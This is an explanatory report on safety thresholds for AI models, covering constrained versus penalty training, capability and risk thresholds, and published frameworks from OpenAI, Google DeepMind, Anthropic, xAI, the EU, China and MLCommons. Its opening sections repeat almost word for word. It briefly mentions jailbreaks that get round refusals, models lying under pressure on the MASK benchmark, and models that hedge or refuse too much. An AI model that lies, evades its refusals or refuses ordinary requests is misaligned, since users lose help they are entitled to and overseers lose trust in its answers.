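# Safety thresholds for trained AI models: how they are set, how compliance is checked, and what happens when competitors face different ones

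## What a safety threshold on a trained model is

A safety threshold is a limit that a trained AI model must stay within while its developer makes the model as capable as possible. It might cap how often a chatbot answers requests it should refuse, how far its answers stray from the safest ones available, or how much damage people could do with its help. Regulators in other industries set similar limits, such as aviation's acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI companies began to publish theirs in late 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen developers have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies as well as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

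People use "threshold" for several different quantities and can easily switch between them without noticing. The clearest sense is the mathematical one, a limit on a loss.

### Loss, and a limit on it

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs score well. The score is usually a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from a target, so lower is better. A common loss is the squared gap between output and target, averaged over many inputs. If the target is 1, an output of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 and an output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

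A developer who cares about both usefulness and safety has two targets and therefore two losses. Performance loss is the distance from the most useful outputs, and safety loss is the distance from the safest ones. For most questions the two targets are close together. They come apart when, say, a user asks for dangerous information, and then no model can bring both losses to zero. A safety threshold, written τ, settles the conflict in a particular way:

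minimise performance loss, subject to safety loss ≤ τ.

A stricter threshold is a lower τ. The developer cannot choose a model whose safety loss is above τ, however useful it is, and picks the most useful of the rest.

In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model a simplified market in which each company faces this problem, and a company that exceeds its τ suffers damage to its reputation. The same problem appears in language model training with the signs reversed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) takes it from Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for training on human feedback. The goal is to maximise the average helpfulness score of the model's answers while keeping their average harmfulness score, or "cost", at or below a fixed limit d. One auxiliary model scores helpfulness and another scores harm.

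The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model can meet it and still give a few very bad answers. Pandit and colleagues accept this for their own method because, they argue, limiting every single answer would make training brittle and focus it on the worst case.

### A worked example with two targets

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how much detail an answer gives about a hazardous procedure, where 0 is the safest answer and 1 the most useful. In the set-up of Jagadeesan and colleagues, the developer labels a fraction α of its training examples with the useful target and the rest with the safe one. With unlimited data, a model that minimises squared error learns to output the weighted average of the two labels, which here is α. Its safety loss, the squared distance from the safe answer, is α², and its performance loss, the squared distance from the useful answer, is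 (1 − α)².

The threshold τ now determines the blend. The developer wants α as high as possible but needs α² ≤ τ, so it chooses α = √τ.

| Safety threshold τ | Highest α allowed | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

The stricter a developer's safety limit already is, the more performance it loses by tightening the limit further. Tightening τ from 0.81 to 0.64 adds 0.03 to performance loss, while the smaller step from 0.36 to 0.25 adds 0.09.

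All of this rests on the distance between the targets. If their squared distance is L* instead of 1, both losses are multiples of L*, and as the targets move together L* shrinks towards zero and the threshold stops costing anything. So the example assumes a conflict between safety and usefulness; it does not demonstrate one. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to evidence that the conflict is real, such as models that hedge too much after training to follow users' intentions, and they concede that some safety goals do not fit the picture. (Their model also restricts α to the range from 0.5 to 1, which makes 0.25 the strictest threshold it admits when L* is 1.)

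### Why a penalty is a different thing

Developers often handle safety by another route. They add the safety loss to the performance loss at a fixed weight c and minimise the sum:

minimise performance loss + c × safety loss.

In the worked example, the sum is (1 − α)² + cα², which is lowest at α = 1/(1 + c). A weight of c = 1 gives α = 0.5, the same result as a threshold of 0.25, and a weight of c = 1/9 gives α = 0.9, the same as a threshold of 0.81, so the two methods look interchangeable in this example.

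The penalty and the constraint give different results if the developer is wrong about the distance between the targets. The penalty fixes the rate at which safety is traded for usefulness, so the level of safety depends on that distance. If the squared distance is 2 instead of 1, a weight of 1/9 still produces α = 0.9, because the distance multiplies both terms alike, but the safety loss is 1.62, twice the intended limit. A constraint of 0.81 would have reduced α to about 0.64, with a performance loss of about 0.26.

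Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case that a weighted penalty can't always replace a limit. In convex problems, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, a weight that reproduces the constrained solution exists under mild conditions, though the developer has to find it. Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and in non-convex problems such a weight may not exist. In their example, the goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as low as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.6. The solution is at the limit, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. The penalty version instead minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight. That curve is shaped like a hill, so its lowest points are at the ends. With c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. With c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where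 sin x is 0 but cos x is at its highest. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives the solution at sin x = 0.6.

Even where a good penalty weight exists, finding it can be slow. Ramirez and colleagues took seven full training runs to search for a penalty weight that would set half of a neural network's parameters to zero.

Their argument about accountability seems to me the more important one for policy, and it needs no mathematics.

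## What a safety threshold on a trained model is

A safety threshold is a limit that a trained AI model must stay within while its developer makes it as capable as possible. It might cap how often a chatbot answers requests it should refuse, how far its answers stray from the safest ones available, or how much damage people could do with its help. Other industries have similar limits, such as the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour that aviation regulators accept. AI companies began publishing theirs in late 2023, when Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen developers have followed, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

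People use the word "threshold" for several different quantities that are easy to confuse. In its clearest sense, a threshold is a mathematical limit on a loss.

### Loss, and a limit on it

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs score well. The score is usually a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from a target, so lower is better. A common loss is the squared gap between output and target, averaged over many inputs. If the target is 1, an output of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 and an output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

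A developer who cares about both usefulness and safety has two targets and therefore two losses. Performance loss is the distance from the most useful outputs, and safety loss is the distance from the safest ones. The targets come apart when, say, a user asks for dangerous information, and then no model can bring both losses to zero. A safety threshold, written τ, settles the conflict in a particular way:

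minimise performance loss, subject to safety loss ≤ τ.

The developer picks the most useful model whose safety loss is no higher than the threshold τ. A lower τ is a stricter threshold.

In *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), each company in a simplified market faces this problem, and exceeding its τ damages its reputation. Language model training can involve the same problem with the signs reversed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) takes this version from Safe RLHF, a 2024 method for training on human feedback. The aim is to maximise the average helpfulness score of the model's answers while keeping their average harmfulness score, or "cost", at or below a fixed limit d. One auxiliary model scores helpfulness and another scores harm.

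The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model can meet it and still give a few very bad answers. Pandit and colleagues accept this in their own method, arguing that a limit on every answer would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst case.

### A worked example with two targets

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how much detail an answer gives about a hazardous procedure, where 0 is the safest answer and 1 is the most useful. In the set-up of Jagadeesan and colleagues, the developer labels a fraction α of its training examples with the useful target and the rest with the safe one. With unlimited data, a model that minimises squared error outputs the weighted average of the two labels, which is α. Its safety loss is its squared distance from the safe answer, α², and its performance loss is its squared distance from the useful answer, (1 − α)².

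The developer wants α as high as possible but must keep α² at or below the threshold τ, so it chooses the blend α = √τ.

| Safety threshold τ | Highest α allowed | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 0 |

The stricter the safety limit already is, the more performance a developer loses by tightening it further. Tightening τ from 0.81 to 0.64 adds 0.03 to performance loss, while tightening it from 0.36 to 0.25, a smaller step, adds 0.09.

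All of this rests on the distance between the targets. If their squared distance is L* instead of 1, both losses scale with L*. As the targets move together L* shrinks towards zero, and the threshold stops costing anything. So the example assumes a conflict between safety and usefulness; it does not demonstrate one. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to signs that the conflict is real, such as models that hedge too much after training to follow users' intentions, and they concede that some safety goals do not fit the picture. (Their model also restricts α to the range from 0.5 to 1, which makes 0.25 the strictest threshold it admits when L* is 1.)

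### Why a penalty is a different thing

Developers often handle safety by another route. They add the safety loss to the performance loss at a fixed weight c and minimise the sum:

minimise performance loss + c × safety loss.

In the worked example, the sum is (1 − α)² + cα², which is lowest at α = 1/(1 + c). A weight of c = 1 and a threshold of 0.25 both give α = 0.5, and a weight of c = 1/9 and a threshold of 0.81 both give α = 0.9, so the two methods appear interchangeable here.

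The penalty and the constraint give different results if the developer is wrong about the distance between the targets, because the penalty fixes only the rate of exchange between safety and usefulness, not the level of safety. If the squared distance is 2 instead of 1, a weight of 1/9 still produces α = 0.9, since the distance multiplies both terms equally, but the safety loss is 1.62, twice the intended limit. A constraint of 0.81 would have reduced α to about 0.64, with a performance loss of about 0.26.

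Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general case in *Position*. In convex problems, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, a weight that reproduces the constrained solution exists under mild conditions, though the developer has to find it. Deep learning problems are rarely convex, and without convexity such a weight may not exist. In their example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as low as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.6. The right answer is at the limit, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. The penalty version instead minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight. That curve is shaped like a hill, so its lowest points are at the ends. With c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1, the same result as having no limit. With c above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x = 0 and the objective is as bad as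 it can be. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives sin x = 0.6.

Even when a good penalty weight exists, finding it can be slow. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find one that left half of a neural network's parameters at zero.

The argument about accountability probably matters more to people outside the company. The finished model either meets a stated limit or doesn't, so other people can check it, and they can see if the developer raises the limit. If safety is instead a penalty in the training objective, the developer can relax it by lowering the penalty's weight, which passes for routine tuning. A model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for a little more helpfulness, with no record that anyone agreed to the trade.

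The criticism does not apply to one type of penalty. Pandit and colleagues penalize the model only for the amount by which its average cost exceeds the limit. If helpfulness scores run from 0 to R, a penalty weight of at least R/ε keeps the best model's overshoot to ε or less, because the penalty for a larger overshoot would exceed any possible gain in helpfulness. With R = 1 and a tolerated overshoot of 0.01, the weight has to be at least 100. The proof concerns the true optimum, which real training may not reach, and in practice they use a moderate fixed weight without calculating R.

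Ramirez and colleagues grant two objections to their position. The first is that some qualities have no natural cut-off, and a penalty describes a soft preference more accurately than a constraint does. The second is that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. They reply that penalties are no better in this respect, which is fair, but a limit imposed during training still doesn't guarantee that the model people use will stay within it.

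### Five quantities with thresholds on them

A threshold on safety loss limits a model's average distance from the safest outputs. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to retrain it or hold it back. The measured loss depends on the person or model that does the scoring, so outsiders can learn little from a threshold such as τ = 0.5 unless they know which scorer was used. Pandit and colleagues give the example of an answer about lock-picking that advises the user to call a locksmith. The harm model from Safe RLHF scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while their own model scored it 0.05.

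A threshold on violation rate limits the share of test prompts on which a model gives a forbidden response. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, by ailabwatch, quotes one from Elon Musk's company xAI, which committed to keeping the answer rate at "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". When a scorer gives every answer either 0 or 1, the violation rate equals the average safety loss. With finer scores, an average loss of 0.05 could mean that one answer in twenty is wholly harmful or that every answer is very slightly harmful. A model that exceeds the limit needs stronger safeguards before release. How strict a limit is also depends on the test prompts. A limit of five per cent on plain requests is much weaker than the same limit on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. ailabwatch complains that xAI did not specify whether its figure covered jailbreaks.

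Capability thresholds concern what a model is able to do, whether or not it would agree to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of being able to provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A developer may cross a capability threshold but must then add safeguards. A model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it can therefore be above a capability threshold and well within a violation-rate limit. Capability thresholds are the most common type in company policies. The Frontier Model Forum explains this as a compromise, because they are easier to measure than risk and closer to actual harm than the size of a training run. However, they can miss the circumstances in which people will use the model.

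A risk threshold limits expected harm, meaning likelihood times severity. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the AI's share of this harm for each route to harm as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success, minus the same product in a world without the AI system. For example, if AI assistance raises the success rate of 1,000 attempted attacks a year from 1 to 3 per cent, and each success causes $1 million in damage, expected harm rises from $10 million to $30 million a year, and the AI's share is $20 million. A developer whose model exceeds the tolerable figure must reduce the risk or narrow the release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks as those that materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than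 $1 billion in damage. As Anterola and colleagues report it, that definition specifies a severity but not a probability, which a risk threshold also needs. The probability is harder to set because AI has nothing like aviation's record of past failures.

Finally, some thresholds are based on size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the number of users instead, placing extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million a month. These thresholds determine who must comply with a rule but do not limit how a model behaves. They are simple to measure but inaccurate in both directions, since a small model can be dangerous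 and a large one harmless. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore recommends using training computation as an initial filter, followed by a closer look at capabilities.

Some thresholds in real policies are hard to classify. A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 if it provides enough assistance with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a capability threshold, but Anterola and colleagues class it as outcome-based, meaning that it depends on harm in the world. They conclude that the same model could cross OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, which describes abilities, without crossing Google DeepMind's.

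### Thresholds that trigger safeguards and thresholds that permit release

Company policies typically use thresholds at two points in a decision. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first an "enabling capability threshold". It marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without further protection. A model that reaches it gets closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The company then uses an "acceptable development or deployment threshold" to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or to train further.

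Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a known chemical weapon. The model has reached the enabling threshold. The company adds filters, trains the model to refuse, tightens the security around it, and must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Only this later judgement resembles the constrained problem, where the finished model must not exceed τ. The enabling threshold serves more to determine whether that constraint applies.

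The release criteria that the Frontier Model Forum collected in 2025 rely heavily on qualitative wording. OpenAI asked whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asked whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) requires risk to be acceptable, with a safety margin, before public release, and leaves the final decision to an overall judgement of the evidence. Such wording gives outsiders no number to test, though it may be reasonable when nobody can estimate the risk well.

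### Who sets the limit, who checks it, and who else has to meet it

A written safety threshold may have a large effect or very little, depending on who chose it, how the model's compliance can be checked, and whether rival developers face the same threshold.

Developers currently choose most of the limits themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents them, holds that the acceptable balance of risk and benefit should ultimately be decided through public debate and suitable institutions. The evidence on this point comes mostly from company policies, statutes and technical standards. Risk models add a different kind of check. They start from a tolerable amount of harm and work back to the limit that would keep harm within it. Documents can establish what a company promised, but checking whether it kept the promise requires other evidence.

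For compliance, that evidence comes from training experiments, the statistics of testing, and case reports and audits of real models. The statistics matter because a test covers only a sample of what users will type. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training against a pessimistic version of the limit, then testing the finished model's safety separately, using an upper confidence bound to allow for sampling error.

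Competition complicates both matters. A company that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. If it counts only the risk that its model adds to what is already available, small additions can build up into a large one, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Anterola and colleagues fear a race to the bottom and propose a minimum threshold for every developer that leaves each free to be stricter. Jagadeesan and colleagues study a market without a common minimum, in which the established company faces a stricter limit because regulators and the public watch it more closely. They find that a newcomer can catch up with less data. This finding is theoretical and depends on stated assumptions. Company policies and laws show which developers face unequal limits now.

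## Published documents: thresholds written by developers, governments and standards bodies

Someone outside a company can check a safety threshold only if they know the limit and the test it applies to, and can run that test. Most published thresholds don't meet all of these conditions. Some contain no number, and others have a number but depend on test questions that only the developer has.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with a published safety framework in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, the Korean company Naver and the chip-maker NVIDIA. According to METR's count, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine of the twelve frameworks include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

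### Cyber thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber attacks, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none. The table draws on the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and on the policy texts that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about. "Uplift" means help beyond what an attacker would otherwise have.

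| Threshold | What a model must do to reach it | Type of wording | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Capability | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Capability | None |
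| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | – | – |

OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, so a tester could in principle check whether a model meets it by letting the model attack a practice network. For Google DeepMind's threshold, which describes harm in the world, a tester would also have to estimate expected harm with and without the model. Even the starting point for that estimate is uncertain, since the figure Anterola and colleagues use for global cybercrime damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

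The two types of wording in the table overlap, because removing a bottleneck already affects attackers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to satisfy Californian and European law, uses the High threshold as the middle of three tiers and adds the condition of "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI therefore describes nearly the same threshold in two ways, once in terms of ability and once partly in terms of uplift. The top tier repeats the Critical wording almost exactly.

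OpenAI's biology threshold does include a comparison. A model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year has an advantage, because the baseline stays where it is when other companies release stronger models. (A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.)

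Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a cyber category for models able to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, but stated that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without defining either. Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber abilities, as Anterola and colleagues note, but the policy does not commit it to adding safeguards in response to any result.

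### How OpenAI decides that a model has reached a threshold

OpenAI's procedure begins with automated tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached that level, or ask for a deeper study involving human experts or outside testers. It then sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

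The indicative scores are the closest thing to a checkable limit in this process, but they aren't part of the threshold definitions. A score also doesn't determine the decision by itself, because OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is defensible because a badly built test can give a misleading score, but it means that an outsider with every score could not be sure which conclusion OpenAI should reach.

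Access is a further obstacle, because outsiders normally have only the public version of the model. OpenAI runs these tests on a version that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, since refusals would hide what the model can do. If the public version fails to break into a practice network, the failure may reflect its refusals rather than its ability. OpenAI treats even results from the version that rarely refuses as a lower bound, because better software around the model may later draw out more ability.

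In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice is cautious, but it makes the official designation ambiguous, because "High" can mean either that a model demonstrated an ability or that OpenAI could not rule it out.

One of OpenAI's thresholds, Critical for self-improvement, contains a number. A model can reach it by producing a generational advance in one fifth of the time an equivalent advance took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and keeping up that pace for several months. However, only OpenAI has the full record of when its models improved and how much of the work an AI system did.

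OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When it wrote the framework, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it did. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

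According to the announcement's plainer paraphrase of the threshold, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, given suitable tools and access and without a human directing every stage. The framework's wording is more demanding because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and to critical systems, neither of which the paraphrase mentions. They may have been left out only because the summary was for general readers, but anyone comparing Astra with another company's model would need to know which description OpenAI had applied.

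OpenAI has since added more steps to the process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These steps give OpenAI more chances to stop a model, but the judgement remains largely its own.

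### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI took a different approach in 2025 by publishing two numbers as conditions for release. In the risk management framework that xAI (2025) issued in August, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

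The limit on restricted queries concerned the more serious danger and was harder to check. xAI developed the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an internal benchmark, so outsiders could not repeat the test on the same questions. They also could not judge how strict the limit was, because they did not know how difficult the questions were.

MASK's designers published a paper on the test, and anyone with access to an xAI model could run a similar one. But xAI's limit of one half would allow a model that lies under pressure in 49 of 100 cases. ailabwatch calls both of xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless", arguing that meeting them is little evidence of safety.

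xAI (2025) kept both numbers in the version of 30 December, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 removed them and did not replace them with another numerical limit on risk. It also dropped the promise to add further thresholds and the names of the tests. In December xAI had named five benchmarks, including MASK and the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work. In June it wrote only that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons risks, and referred elsewhere to "a set of benchmarks".

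In the new framework, xAI does not explain the change. It has not replaced the number with a new limit or with a better test, which could have been a good reason to drop it. Because the 2026 version gives no figure, readers can no longer object that the permitted rate of dishonesty is too high, as they could when the 2025 versions set it at one half.

xAI does still publish results. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), issued in April while the numerical limits were in force, it reports how often the model responded to harmful queries, and concludes that in chat mode the model refuses almost all of them even under attack. It also gave outside evaluators an early version of the model to test. The refusal rates come from xAI's own set of queries, however, so readers have to trust the company's choice of questions as well as its arithmetic.

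### The EU's Code of Practice

Much of the language in xAI's new framework comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security covers "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyber attacks and loss of control over a model.

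Signatories must decide how much of each of these risks they will accept, normally by defining risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has already reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability or safeguards that work less well than expected. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

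The Code therefore requires developers to set a threshold but lets them choose its level. Suppose a company decides that its model may answer at most 5 per cent of a set of dangerous questions, and adds a safety margin of 2 percentage points. It would then release the model only if the measured rate was 3 per cent or lower. An outsider who knew the threshold and the margin and had the questions could check the decision.

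OpenAI and xAI instead use words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate". In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sets out three tiers for cyber attacks and calls them "measurable thresholds", but gives no figures for the acceptable level of risk or the margin. OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, and calls its approach exploratory.

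xAI is vaguer still. Its statement that it reviews the tiers for each category of risk and incorporates "appropriate safety margins" matches a sentence in OpenAI's document word for word. OpenAI's sentence refers to tiers that a reader can find a page later. xAI's framework does not set any out.

Regulators may see more than the public does. OpenAI describes its published document as a summary of a fuller framework, and the Code requires developers to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Developers may therefore have set numbers that the public text omits, but outsiders cannot check.

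### China's national standard

China has published numerical thresholds of the kind that the European Code leaves companies to set. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard is recommended, not legally binding, but it matters in practice because companies must assess a public chatbot's safety when they register it with the authorities. Most of its numerical tests come from a technical document that the same standards committee issued in 2024.

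A provider has to build three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refusal rate of at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | Refusal rate of at most 5% |

For the general test, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and a model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. For each refusal test, they draw at least 300 questions. In a sample of 300, a model may answer up to 15 questions that it should refuse, which is almost exactly xAI's former limit of 1 in 20, though the two limits cover different subjects.

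The Chinese standard's limit on wrongful refusals is unusual. Without it, a provider could pass the safety test with a model that refused everything. Developers elsewhere usually leave this problem to the market, reasoning that customers will abandon a chatbot that won't help them. The limit acts as a second threshold, in effect a crude cap on performance loss.

An outsider can read exactly what a provider has to achieve but cannot easily repeat the test, because each provider assembles its own questions. The standard fixes how many questions there must be and which risks they must cover, but providers can still choose easy ones, so two services with a 95 per cent refusal rate may have been tested on questions of very different difficulty.

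What counts as "acceptable" also depends on the list of risks. The list begins with content that conflicts with "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power, and includes discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A high pass rate therefore partly measures political compliance and is not equivalent to a low rate of dangerous answers in another country's test.

### AILuminate and comparison with reference models

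MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains benchmarks, runs its own safety test so that developers don't choose the questions. Its AILuminate benchmark, first released in December 2024, covers twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and help with indiscriminate weapons. The first version has about 24,000 prompts, half of them for practice and half hidden from developers. A group of AI models checks each response against the benchmark's rules, and the share of responses that break them is the tested system's violation rate.

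MLCommons converts that rate into one of five grades. It bases the top grade on a fixed number and the other four on how the system compares with a reference built from small, openly available models that did well on the same test.

| Grade | Violation rate | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | Below 1% |
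| Good | From 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

A relative grade can change while the system stays the same. Suppose a chatbot with a violation rate of 2.5 per cent earns a Good. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference with a rate of 1 per cent, the same chatbot drops to Fair. Relative grades are useful for encouraging everyone to keep up with good practice, but less useful for judging how much harm a system will do, because a Good only means that its violation rate is close to that of a particular group of models, which might be poor.

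AILuminate is easier to trust than a company's own test because the developer neither writes the hidden prompts nor scores the answers. But MLCommons does not require anyone to earn a rating of Good before releasing a system. A regulator or customer would have to set that requirement.

### A proposed common limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model. Its logarithm is the ordinary training loss for language models. Developers would agree to a minimum for this loss, rather than a maximum as with safety loss, until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

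According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki put the log-perplexity of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more between about 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely continuations, and 0.7 to a choice between about 2. Much of the change in ability thus falls within a small numerical range, where small differences in measurement could matter a lot.

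The test data come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which outsiders don't have. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their figures hard to compare. He also concedes that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still gain dangerous abilities. The proposal does use a quantity that every developer already measures, but no other developer had agreed to the proposal when The Vanguard USA reported on it.

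### What an outsider could check

The table compares the main texts by how much a person outside the company could verify.

| Threshold | Number | Who holds the test | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None | The company | Very little, because expected harm depends on a disputed baseline |
| OpenAI, cyber | None in the definitions | The company | Some abilities, with a version of the model that does not refuse |
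| EU Code of Practice | Each developer chooses | Each developer | Whether a developer has published criteria |
| xAI, restricted queries (dropped in 2026) | Fewer than 1 in 20 | The company | Similar questions, but not the same ones |
| Chinese national standard | 90%, 95% and 5% | Each provider | The rules, but not the provider's questions |
| AILuminate | 0.1% for the top grade, ratios for the rest | MLCommons | A grade from an independent body |
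| xAI, MASK (dropped in 2026) | Under 1 in 2 | Published benchmark | Most of the result |

The easiest limit to check was also one of the least demanding. There is some reason to expect this, because violation rates and public benchmark scores are simple to measure. The dangers that worry companies most are harder to measure, since they involve rare events, secret test material and abilities hidden by a public model's refusals. A developer that published all its biology questions would make its claim easier to verify, but would also help people with bad intentions and let other developers train their models to pass. It could avoid most of this problem by giving the questions to a trusted outside tester instead.

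### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest assessment of company texts. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management.

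In their ideal framework, a company first states the greatest risk it will tolerate, as a probability and a severity. It then translates that limit into pairs of measurable conditions. In each pair, if a model's score on a test of dangerous ability reaches a set level, its safeguards must also reach a set level. The company explains why each pair keeps risk within the limit. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, the company pauses.

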